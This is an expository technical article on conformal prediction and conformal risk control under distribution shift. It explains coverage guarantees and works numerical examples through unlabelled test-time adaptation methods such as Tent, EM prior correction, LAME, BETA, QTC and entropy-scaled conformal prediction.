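# Test-Time Adaptation Without Labels and Conformal Risk Control Under Distribution Shift

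## Prediction sets, risk control and distribution shift

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's single guess into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. An image classifier might return one animal for an easy photograph and three for a hard one. If the user asks for 90% coverage, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true label on average. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s onwards. The guarantee holds for any model, even a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, provided that new examples behave like the labelled examples used to set the size of the sets.

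That assumption often fails in deployment, for example when a camera moves, the season changes, or a hospital starts to see different patients. Test-time adaptation is a separate remedy that changes a trained model, or only its outputs, during deployment, using only unlabelled inputs. It can lower the error rate, but it carries no guarantee of its own. We would therefore like a model that adjusts to the new data and prediction sets whose error guarantee still holds there. Below, the source is the distribution that supplied the labelled calibration data, and the target is the shifted distribution encountered in deployment.

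### From scores to prediction sets

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of the method. It trains the model on one part of the labelled data and uses the other part, the calibration set, only to measure the trained model's errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the procedure in four steps, using an image classifier whose final layer, the softmax, gives every class an estimated probability.

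1. Choose a score, a number saying how badly a candidate label fits an input. Here it is one minus the softmax probability of that label, so a low score means a good fit.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. This value is the threshold, λ.
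4. For a new input, score every possible label. The prediction set consists of all labels whose score is at or below λ.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so λ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the set for a new image contains every class with a softmax probability of at least 0.17. An image with a probability of 0.95 on one class gets a single label, and a blurred one with probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 gets three.

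Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Under the assumption discussed below, split conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − α, and if no two scores tie, coverage exceeds that level by at most 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold even for a bad classifier, but its prediction sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

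### Why the new example's rank is enough

The assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card affects which cards can come next.

Adding the unknown score of the new image's true label to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores. If the 100 examples are exchangeable, the new score's rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the general case, where the ranks run from 1 to *n* + 1. The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This happens exactly when it does not exceed the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, which is the condition for the true label to enter the set. Ties can only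 raise the probability. The argument does not use any property of the classifier.

The argument also assumes that all 100 scores come from the same score function, and that the calibration examples did not influence that function in a way that the new example did not. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes an engineer who compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error, and then calibrates it on the same examples. Coverage of 1 − α is no longer guaranteed, even with exchangeable data, because the choice of model depended on the 99 calibration examples but not on the new one. Adaptation raises a related difficulty, since it can change the score function after calibration.

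The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the remaining 10%, and the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B. Overall coverage is 90%, as required, even though the sets are useless for members of group B.

### Conformal risk control

A miss is an all-or-nothing error, which is too crude a measure for many tasks. When a program outlines a tumour, for example, leaving out half of it is a worse error than leaving out two pixels. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the method from misses to other losses. Conformal risk control (CRC) requires a loss that never exceeds some bound B and never rises as λ increases and enlarges the set. The fraction of tumour pixels left out is such a loss. Risk is the expected loss. When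 the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, risk is one minus coverage.

Write R̂(λ) for the empirical risk, the average loss over the calibration set at threshold λ. The rule is to use the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. (There are technical conditions: the loss must be right-continuous in λ, and the largest threshold must bring every loss down to α or below.)

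For n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition is 0.99 · R̂(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so the empirical risk must be at most 9/99, or about 0.091. With misses as the loss, at most 9 of the 99 calibration sets may miss. The smallest threshold that achieves this is the 90th smallest score, the same threshold that split conformal prediction gives. The safety margin shrinks as n grows, and with 1,000 calibration examples the empirical risk may be as high as 0.0991. With only 8 examples, the term B/(n + 1) is 1/9, which already exceeds α, so no threshold satisfies the condition and the rule uses the largest λ available.

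The proof starts with the case where the new example's label is known. All n + 1 losses can then be averaged, and λ* is the smallest threshold at which that average is at most α. Reordering the examples does not change λ*, so by exchangeability the new example has the same expected loss at λ* as every other example, and that expected loss is at most α. In practice the new example's loss is unknown, so the rule replaces it with its largest possible value, B. This can only raise the average, so the rule's threshold is at least λ*. Since a larger threshold never increases the loss, the new example's expected loss at the rule's threshold is also at most α.

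Plugging in the worst case makes the rule only slightly more cautious than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) for independent, non-negative losses that do not jump at any threshold fixed in advance. In the example with 99 calibration images, the risk would lie between 0.08 and 0.10. They tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with the fraction of missed polyp pixels as the loss, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images. The average risk over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987.

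The condition that the loss must not rise with λ is essential, and some losses violate it. The share of wrong labels in a set, for instance, can rise as the set grows. For such losses, the same paper constructs cases in which the rule's actual risk is arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. A simple fix is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at any threshold from λ upwards, but this makes the sets needlessly large unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead bounds how far the risk can exceed its target, and this bound tends to zero as the calibration set grows.

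### On average, or for most calibration sets?

The conformal risk control (CRC) guarantee bounds the expected loss averaged over both calibration sets and new examples. A user has only one calibration set, and the expected loss on new examples given that set can exceed the target level.

For split conformal prediction with n independent calibration examples and no ties, coverage across calibration sets follows exactly a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), whenever these are whole numbers. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation of about 0.03. Somewhat under half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and coverage of 86% is not rare. Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples, so they suggest using about that many.

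An average guarantee bounds the risk averaged over both calibration sets and new examples, so the risk can exceed α for some calibration sets. A high-probability guarantee is stricter. It holds the calibration data fixed, averages the risk over new examples only, and requires the result to be at most α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives both definitions.

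Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, show how to choose λ so that the true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For each λ, their method computes an upper confidence bound, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then selects the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and at every larger one. Their simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(log(1/δ) / (2n)) to the empirical risk of a loss that is at most 1. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, this margin is 0.034, so the empirical risk must be below 0.066, whereas CRC allows up to 0.0991. With 99 examples, the margin is 0.108, which already exceeds α, so no λ qualifies.

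Bates and colleagues offer this bound only as an illustration and recommend sharper ones. For losses that are either 0 or 1, they recommend an exact binomial calculation, which makes the small example workable. With 99 examples and δ = 0.1, at most 5 of the calibration sets may miss, so the stronger guarantee requires raising λ from the 90th smallest score to the 94th.

| Calibration examples | Average guarantee: misses allowed | High-probability guarantee (δ = 0.1, exact binomial): misses allowed |
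|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9 | 5 |

High-probability guarantees also need stronger assumptions. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-probability results assume independent draws from one distribution, because the distribution of observed scores must be close to the true one, and exchangeability alone does not ensure this. There are other variants, such as the guarantee in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which covers a whole sequence of thresholds recomputed as calibration data accumulate. It matters which kind of guarantee a method offers, since a 10% risk on average and a 10% risk with 90% confidence can require quite different sets.

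### Three kinds of shift

Both kinds of guarantee apply to new examples from the source distribution. Bates and colleagues note that the model's training data may come from anywhere, but the calibration and test data must share a distribution. When they do not, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its builders calibrated it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but in use 5% of the patients are infants and 95% are adults. The mixture of scans has changed, but the probability of each disease given a particular scan has not.

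Label shift is a change in class frequencies while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a clinic that calibrates a flu classifier in June and uses it in January will see many more flu patients, but with much the same symptoms as flu patients had in June. Label shift can change the probability of a label given the input, which stays fixed under covariate shift. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is nine times as common among patients with flu as among other patients. When 10% of all patients have flu, 50% of those with the pattern have flu. When 50% of all patients have flu, the figure rises to 90%.

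Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of the label given the input. Label shift usually causes a manageable form of it, as in the flu clinic, where the new class frequencies determine the whole change. Conditional shift without this structure is harder to handle. For example, if a hospital adopts a narrower definition of a disease, a scan that counted as positive last year may count as negative today. The new scans could still be identical to those in the calibration set.

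In principle, weighting the calibration examples can restore the coverage guarantee under any distribution shift, provided that the target contains nothing the source rules out. Each example's weight is the probability of its input-label pair under the target divided by its probability under the source. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in general in their textbook. They also explain why the result is useful in practice mainly for covariate shift, where the ratio depends only on the input, and label shift, where it depends only on the class. In both cases, estimating the ratio does not require knowing how inputs and labels go together in the target.

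### Day images and night images

A small example makes the damage concrete. Suppose a classifier names the vehicle in images from a road camera. Its operator has calibrated it for a miss rate of 10%, on images of which 80% came from the daytime. At the resulting threshold, the prediction sets miss the true label for 5% of day images and for 30% of night images. Overall,

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%,

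and the operator has what the guarantee offers. Then the camera moves to a road where most of the traffic passes after dark, and only 20% of the images are day images. With the same classifier and the same threshold, the miss rate becomes

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

This is a covariate shift. The labelling has not changed, and night images are as hard as they were before, but the prediction sets now miss two and a half times as often as the operator intended.

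Night images tend to have high scores, and the calibration set contains few of them, so a new image from the new road is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the scores. Its score exceeds the threshold 25% of the time, compared with 10% under exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the same effect in their textbook with two groups of inputs. When the group with low scores is over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold is too low for the target.

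Even before the camera moved, the sets had a 30% miss rate at night. The 10% overall miss rate is an average over day and night images, so it allowed this, just as the sets in the earlier example could fail everyone in group B. If only the mix of day and night images changes, the overall miss rate varies linearly from 5% with only day images to 30% with only night images. A shift towards day images would therefore have made the sets more conservative than necessary.

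If the operator had foreseen the problem and had enough labelled night images, they could have calibrated separate thresholds for day and night, each on its own images. The miss rate would then be at most 10% in each group, and so in any mixture of the two. But this only works for groups identified in advance, and rain, a dirty lens and an unfamiliar type of van would each need a group too. Coverage of 1 − α for every possible input would handle all these cases, since it implies coverage under every covariate shift. The textbook shows that for continuous inputs, no method can achieve such coverage for every distribution without resorting to uninformative sets.

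The operator can tell from many unlabelled images of the new road that the share of night images has gone from 20% to 80%, and can correct the threshold for this change by counting day and night images. With raw images, which have thousands of dimensions, the ratio between target and source probabilities is much harder to estimate. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of evaluating such quantities has held back the use of conformal methods under shift. Any such correction also assumes that night images on the new road are as hard as night images on the old one. Counting images cannot confirm this, so *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) leaves whatever unlabelled diagnostics cannot detect to a labelled audit.

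So the operator has target inputs and no target labels. Which guarantees can the operator still give?

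## Adapting a model's outputs without labels

Before changing the threshold, the operator of the road camera could try to improve the classifier's answers on the new road. Test-time adaptation usually does this by changing some of the model's weights. Output-space adaptation keeps the weights fixed and corrects the class probabilities that the model returned for a batch of target inputs, without changing their format. Some of these methods also use the class frequencies in the source data or the network's internal features for each input.

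This suits models that outsiders can use only through a paid interface. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access covers the weights and gradients. Grey-box access covers some internal quantities, such as features or logits (the raw numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities). With black-box access, the user sends an input and receives only probabilities. Providers often hide the logits because revealing them makes the model easier to copy.

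### Changing the weights: Tent and ETA

The best-known methods that do change weights try to make the model more confident on the target data. They measure its uncertainty about an input by the entropy of its K class probabilities,

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. Entropy tends to rise with the size of the shift. Tent, a method from 2021, therefore takes a gradient step on each incoming batch to lower the average entropy. It changes only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers. ETA, from 2022, is more selective. As Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, describe it, ETA drops inputs whose outputs resemble those it has already seen, gives more weight to low-entropy inputs, and then takes a single gradient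 step.

A model's predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, explain how this happens when several batches in a row contain only one class. Each step moves the decision boundary further from that class, until it passes the examples of another class, which the model then confidently mislabels. In their experiments, entropy fell whether accuracy was improving or collapsing, so an operator without labels could not have known which was happening. When they tuned Tent's settings for one kind of target data and used them on another, accuracy fell by up to 66 percentage points.

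### Changing the temperature

The simplest output correction raises every probability to the same power and renormalises:

p′ₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

T is the temperature. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities and values above 1 flatten them. Textbooks usually divide the logits by T before the softmax, which gives the same result. Zhang and colleagues class temperature scaling as grey-box because this form uses logits, but exact probabilities are enough, though rounded ones can cause trouble. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the caller. Its interface rounds to two decimals and sometimes returns exact zeros, which stay zero at any temperature. Their temperature results for Jev varied by up to 3.1 points depending on the small number they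 substituted for the zeros.

Changing the temperature T never changes how the model ranks the classes for a given input, so it affects the model's confidence but not its top prediction. Choosing T well normally requires labelled data, because T should make the model's confidence match its accuracy. Minimising entropy cannot replace the labels, because lowering T always lowers the entropy for any input with a single most probable class. Minimisation would therefore drive T towards zero and put all the probability on that class.

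A temperature fitted on labelled source data may also fit the target badly. Iqbal and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after changing the class frequencies of five text datasets. The shift increased the error more for temperature-scaled probabilities than for raw ones in 31 of 35 model-dataset pairs. One possible reason is that T is the same for every class. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that, even without a shift, the average prediction after temperature scaling can differ systematically from the true class frequencies.

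### Correcting the class frequencies

If the target has different class frequencies, each class needs its own correction. Write π(y) for the frequency of class y in the source and q(y) for its frequency in the target. Bayes' rule then gives

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · q(y)/π(y) / Σⱼ p(j | x) · q(j)/π(j).

In the earlier example, where flu rises from 10% to 50% of patients, the formula multiplies the probability of flu by 5 and the probability of no flu by 5/9, then rescales the two to sum to 1. A predicted 50% chance of flu becomes 90%.

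The target frequencies are usually unknown. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates them from unlabelled inputs with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data, which in this case are the labels.

1. Start with q equal to the source frequencies π.
2. Correct the probabilities of every target input with the formula above.
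3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs, and use the result as the new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of patients with and without flu returns a flu probability of 0.9 for one pattern of symptoms and 0.1 for another. In winter, 74 of 100 new patients show the first pattern. The average flu probability is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69, which becomes the first new estimate of q, the proportion of patients with flu. Correcting the predictions with this estimate and averaging again gives 0.76, then 0.78 after another round, and the estimates converge to 0.80. This is correct if 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients show the first pattern, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The final flu probabilities for the two patterns are 0.97 and 0.31. Averaging the original predictions without correcting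 them would have missed over a third of the increase in q from 0.5 to 0.8.

Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally frequent classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the EM estimate of its share was 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true frequencies would have given 94.0%. On three medical datasets in which the rarer class made up 20% of the test cases, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. When the frequencies had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy on the artificial data by 0.1 points. They therefore suggest running a likelihood-ratio test first and correcting only if the change in frequencies is significant.

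The procedure is exact only under label shift, and only if the original probabilities are correct for the source. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that later work rarely mentions the second condition. The first condition matters for the road camera. Under covariate shift, the probability of a label given the image does not change, so if the classifier's probabilities were correct, they would need no adjustment, but EM would still distort them whenever the new road had a different mix of vehicles.

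Users of a hosted model may also lack the source frequencies, since they may not know what data it learned from. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the model's average prediction on unlabelled source inputs. On financial news, Jev's average prediction for the neutral class was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. Starting EM from the true frequencies would treat this bias as a shift, and in their tests it made the calibration error worse than no correction did. Starting from the average prediction lowered Jev's error by 2.7 points on the financial data and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no significant effect on three other datasets. These gains are modest. On hate speech the error fell from 27.1% to 25.4%, while recalibration on labelled source data followed by EM lowered it to 7.1%.

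EM also multiplies each probability by a factor, so it cannot raise a probability that the model set to exactly zero. Jev gave the true label a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. If the score is one minus the probability, such a label scores 1, and every threshold below 1 excludes it.

Small batches add noise to the estimated class frequencies, especially when there are many classes. ROID, which updates weights and corrects class frequencies, replaces a batch's average prediction p̂ with (p̂ + γ)/(1 + γK), where K is the number of classes and γ sets the amount of smoothing. According to *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), the smoothing is meant to keep the correction from favouring any class when the batch looks balanced.

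### Letting similar inputs share a label

Temperature changes and prior correction each treat two inputs in a batch identically if the model gives them the same probabilities. Boudiaf and colleagues' method, LAME, also uses the similarity between inputs. For example, consecutive frames from a road camera often show the same van, so a blurred frame between two sharp ones should probably get the same label as its neighbours.

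For each input i in the batch, LAME looks for new probabilities zᵢ that stay close to the model's output pᵢ but agree with those of similar inputs. It minimises

Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ pᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far zᵢ has moved from pᵢ. In the second, wᵢⱼ is the affinity between inputs i and j, a number that is larger when the network's internal features for the two are closer. The product zᵢ · zⱼ is large when both inputs put their probability on the same class. To find the solution, LAME starts from the model's outputs and repeats the update

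zᵢₖ ∝ pᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ),

renormalising each time, until the values settle.

Suppose the model gives the blurred frame a probability of 0.45 for "van" and 0.55 for "lorry". Its two neighbours each have 0.9 for "van" and 0.1 for "lorry", and its affinity with each of them is 1. In the first update, LAME multiplies the van probability by exp(1.8), about 6.05, and the lorry probability by exp(0.2), about 1.22. After renormalisation, the van probability is 0.80. If the blurred frame showed a lorry of similar shape and colour, the same calculation would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

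LAME works best when neighbouring inputs share labels. On streams where inputs of the same class or from the same video arrived together, Boudiaf and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, and by 15 points on one dataset. On randomly ordered, class-balanced batches it did not help, and at worst it lowered accuracy by about half a point. Averaged over seven test scenarios, LAME raised one image classifier's accuracy from 52.1% to 55.7%, while Tent lowered it to 49.7%. Another version of the same network, trained slightly differently, scored 53.4% without adaptation, 57.7% with LAME and 28.5% with Tent.

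The new probabilities LAME gives an image depend on the other images in its batch. This matters for conformal prediction because the same image and label can have different scores in different batches. LAME also computes affinities from the model's own features, which a strict black-box interface does not return, so the user would have to take features from another network.

### Black-box adaptation in 2026

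Zhang and colleagues argue that output corrections offer "limited adaptive capacity" because they only process final predictions. Their method, BETA, changes the input image instead. It learns a frame 16 pixels wide and adds it to every image before the black-box model receives it. Learning the frame requires gradients, which the black-box model's interface does not supply, so BETA gets them from a small local model.

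For each image, BETA mixes the two models' probabilities, weighting the local model by 0.4 and the black-box model by 0.6, and adjusts the frame to lower the entropy of the mixture. This entropy contains a term that grows as the two models disagree, so the frame cannot achieve a low entropy merely by making the local model confident in a label to which the black-box model gives a low probability. BETA also skips images on which the local model is very uncertain, and penalises frames that change its predictions too much.

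Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They adapted an image classifier with 87 million parameters.

| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 55.5% |
| LAME | Output probabilities | 54.1% |
| Tent | Normalisation weights | 59.6% |
| BETA | Input image | 62.6% |
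| ETA | Normalisation weights | 65.8% |

Tent's accuracy on foggy images fell from 65.7% to 2.2%, a drop that is not visible in its average. BETA needs only one query per image and improved on the unadapted model for every corruption. On Clarifai's commercial image classifier, BETA raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 54.7%, while LAME lowered it to 43.2%.

An ablation supports the criticism of output methods. Mixing the two models' outputs without changing the input gave 54.2%, which is also below the unadapted model. But the main comparison used the setting in which Boudiaf and colleagues had already found that LAME does not help. Zhang and colleagues also tried batches with very uneven class frequencies, the condition that most favors LAME, but they tested BETA on them, not LAME. Their results show that correcting the outputs does little against blur and noise. The results provide much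 weaker evidence about changes in class frequencies, for which prior correction has a sound basis.

Earlier attempts to adapt inputs without access to the model's gradients were fragile. *SODA* (2023) trains a network to modify test images, estimating the gradients by querying the black-box model with many slightly different versions. It uses only the model's confident predictions as labels, because training on wrong predictions damaged the images. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a related approach that minimised entropy through 16 queries per image reduced accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 4.1%. A survey from July 2026, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, concludes that unsupervised adaptation in the strict black-box setting "remains largely open".

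### What adaptation does to a calibrated threshold

Whichever method the operator picks, they must apply a threshold calibrated on the unadapted model to the adapted probabilities. Suppose calibration gave λ = 0.70, where a label's score is one minus its probability. The prediction set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

For one image, the model returns (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), so the set contains the first two labels. Applying a temperature of one half squares these probabilities and renormalises them to about (0.74, 0.25, 0.01). The second label then drops out of the set, even though there is no new information about the vehicle in the picture. If the original probabilities were correct, the chance that the set contains the true label has fallen from 95% to 60%.

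Applying the same change to the calibration examples and choosing the threshold again leaves every prediction set as it was before the change if each score s is replaced with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function. The order of the scores stays the same, so if the threshold was the 90th smallest calibration score, λ, it is now g(λ). A label enters the new set when g(s) ≤ g(λ), which happens exactly when s ≤ λ. For instance, if p is the probability the model gives a label, scoring labels by −log p instead of 1 − p changes the scores but not the prediction sets.

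After recalibration, adaptation matters only where it changes the order of the combined calibration and test scores. A temperature change preserves the order of labels within an image, but not always between images, because each image's probabilities are renormalised by their own sum. For example, the label with probability 0.35 above ranks slightly ahead of the first label of an image with probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Squaring and renormalising lowers the 0.35 to 0.25 and raises the 0.34 to 0.35, which reverses their order. With two classes, the new probability is an increasing function of the old one, so the order cannot change and temperature scaling followed by recalibration has no effect. Prior correction reorders scores even with two classes, because it raises the probability of one class and lowers that of the other.

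Reordering can help a great deal. Suppose that some adaptation made night images easier relative to day images, so that after recalibration the road camera's miss rates were 9% by day and 14% by night, instead of 5% and 30%. On the old road, with 80% day images, the overall rate would still be 10%. On the new road, with 20% day images, it would be

0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 14% = 13%,

compared with 25% before. A strictly increasing change of all the scores would have left it at 25%. Even so, recalibration uses source labels, so it guarantees 10% only on the old road, and only if the adaptation treats calibration and new examples alike.

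### Why better accuracy is not enough

A gain in accuracy does not necessarily improve coverage, because accuracy depends only on whether the true label ranks first. Coverage depends on whether the true label's score is at or below the threshold, even when another label ranks first.

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 target images, every prediction set includes the model's top label. Before adaptation, the top label is correct for 700 images, and the set contains the true label for 220 of the other 300, so coverage is 92%. Adaptation corrects 50 of the 300 mistakes, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. But it also makes the model more confident in its remaining 250 mistakes, and the set now contains the true label for only 90 of them, so coverage falls to 84%.

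Entropy minimisation can easily have this effect because it rewards confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones. Kasa and colleagues note that updating the model can act as a distribution shift for conformal prediction. In their experiments on shifted data, coverage stayed below the target level with or without adaptation.

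## Adjusting prediction sets from unlabelled confidence

Adaptation alone left coverage on shifted data below its target, so the operator of the road camera still has to raise the threshold. How far to raise it depends on the scores of the true labels on the new road, which the operator does not have, but the operator can see how confident the classifier is. If its highest class probability was usually above 0.9 on the old road and is now often near 0.5, the images have probably become harder and the prediction sets should grow. Several methods use this confidence to compute a new threshold. They often bring coverage close to its target, but any guarantees apply only to special kinds of shift.

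### QTC: a stricter error level on the source

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, proposed Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC). It still calibrates on labelled source data, but with an error level β in place of α. If the target is harder than the source, some β below α gives a threshold that misses a share α of the target labels. QTC estimates this β by comparing the model's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, on source and target inputs. It makes two estimates:

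- QTC-T finds the confidence level below which a share α of the target inputs lie. Its estimate of β is the share of source inputs below that level.
- QTC-S finds the confidence level below which a share 1 − α of the source inputs lie. Its estimate of β is the share of target inputs at or above that level.

Suppose α = 0.1 and 10% of the images from the new road have confidence below 0.40, compared with 3% of those from the old road. QTC-T then gives β = 0.03. If 10% of the old images have confidence of 0.99 or above, but only 5% of the new images do, QTC-S gives β = 0.05. QTC takes the smaller value, 0.03. With 999 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 900th smallest score to the 970th.

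Yilmaz and Heckel take the smaller value because each estimate can fail in a different range of confidence. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a dataset may have few low-confidence inputs, which makes QTC-T unreliable. QTC-S uses the upper end of the range, but it breaks down when nearly every confidence is close to 1, as happened in their test with a network trained to handle several image domains. Taking the smaller β is also cautious, since it can only enlarge the sets. But β can still exceed α. If the model is more confident on the target than on the source, both estimates do, and the sets become smaller than without QTC.

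The source in the main experiments was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or a dataset built from it. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, split conformal prediction with a 90% target covered only 38% of the true labels. Yilmaz and Heckel report that QTC closed most of the coverage gap on this and several other natural shifts. It did better than neural networks trained on 90 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet to predict the right threshold from confidence statistics.

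### A shift for which QTC provably works

The theorem behind QTC covers a toy problem with two equally frequent classes, say vans and lorries. One feature, the vehicle's shape, always indicates the right class, though more strongly for some vehicles than for others. The other feature, the lane, usually matches the class because most lorries use one lane and most vans use the other. Only the share of vehicles in their usual lane changes between source and target. The classifier is a logistic regression on both features. If α is below the classifier's error rate on the source, the coverage of QTC-T on the target converges to 1 − α as the datasets grow.

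For example, suppose 10% of source vehicles and 40% of target vehicles are in the unusual lane. The classifier mislabels half of these and no others, so its error rate is 5% on the source and 20% on the target. Let α = 0.04. The correct target threshold misses 4% of all target vehicles, which is 10% of those in the unusual lane. On the source, the same threshold also misses 10% of the vehicles in the unusual lane, but this is only 1% of all source vehicles, so the correct β is 0.01.

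QTC-T finds this value without labels. The 4% of target images with the lowest confidence also come from the group in the unusual lane, where shape and lane disagree, and make up 10% of that group. On the source, the same confidence threshold again selects 10% of the group, which is 1% of all vehicles.

The share of images that QTC-T counts matches the share that the prediction sets miss, but they are different images. With two classes, a set misses the true label only when it contains just the wrong one, which requires a confident error. The shares match because both kinds of image belong to one group, and the shift changes the size of that group but not its composition. A real shift may not have this structure. If the new road also had worse lighting, vehicles in the unusual lane could become harder to recognise, and the two shares could diverge.

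The finite-sample bound is also loose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in β is at most √(2 log(16/δ) / (nc)), where c = (1 − p_target)(1 − p_source)² and p is the share of vehicles in their usual lane. In the example, c is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004. For δ = 0.1 and a million examples, the bound is about 0.05, five times the value of β that QTC-T is meant to estimate. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees little at ordinary sample sizes.

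### ECP and EACP: scaling by entropy

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, use entropy instead of the highest probability. Their simpler method, Entropy scaled Conformal Prediction (ECP), works as follows:

1. Choose λ on the source calibration set as usual.
2. Compute the entropy of the model's class probabilities for every target input.
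3. Let u be the 1 − α quantile of these entropies. For α = 0.1, nine tenths of the target inputs have an entropy of at most u.
4. Multiply every class probability by max(1, u), and include each label whose scaled probability is at least 1 − λ.

When the score is one minus the probability, this is the same as replacing λ with

λ′ = 1 − (1 − λ) / max(1, u)ᵏ,

where k = 1. A quadratic version uses k = 2. The maximum with 1 ensures that ECP never makes a set smaller than split conformal prediction would, a safeguard that QTC lacks.

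Suppose the road classifier uses λ = 0.70, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.30 to be included in the prediction set. On the new road, u = 1.5. Linear scaling lowers the required probability to 0.30/1.5 = 0.20, and quadratic scaling lowers it to 0.30/2.25, or about 0.13. If an image's five largest probabilities are 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, its set contains one label without scaling, two with linear scaling and three with quadratic scaling.

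Every image gets the same new threshold, so ECP, like QTC, never changes the order of the scores. The second method, Entropy base-Adapted Conformal Prediction (EACP), can change the order because it first runs ETA on each batch, updating the model's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. EACP then applies the same scaling to the updated model's outputs, keeping the λ from the original model. Suppose the update lowers u to 1.2 and changes the largest probabilities above to 0.60, 0.22, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. Under quadratic scaling, a label then needs a probability of at least 0.30/1.44, or about 0.21, so the set shrinks from three labels to two.

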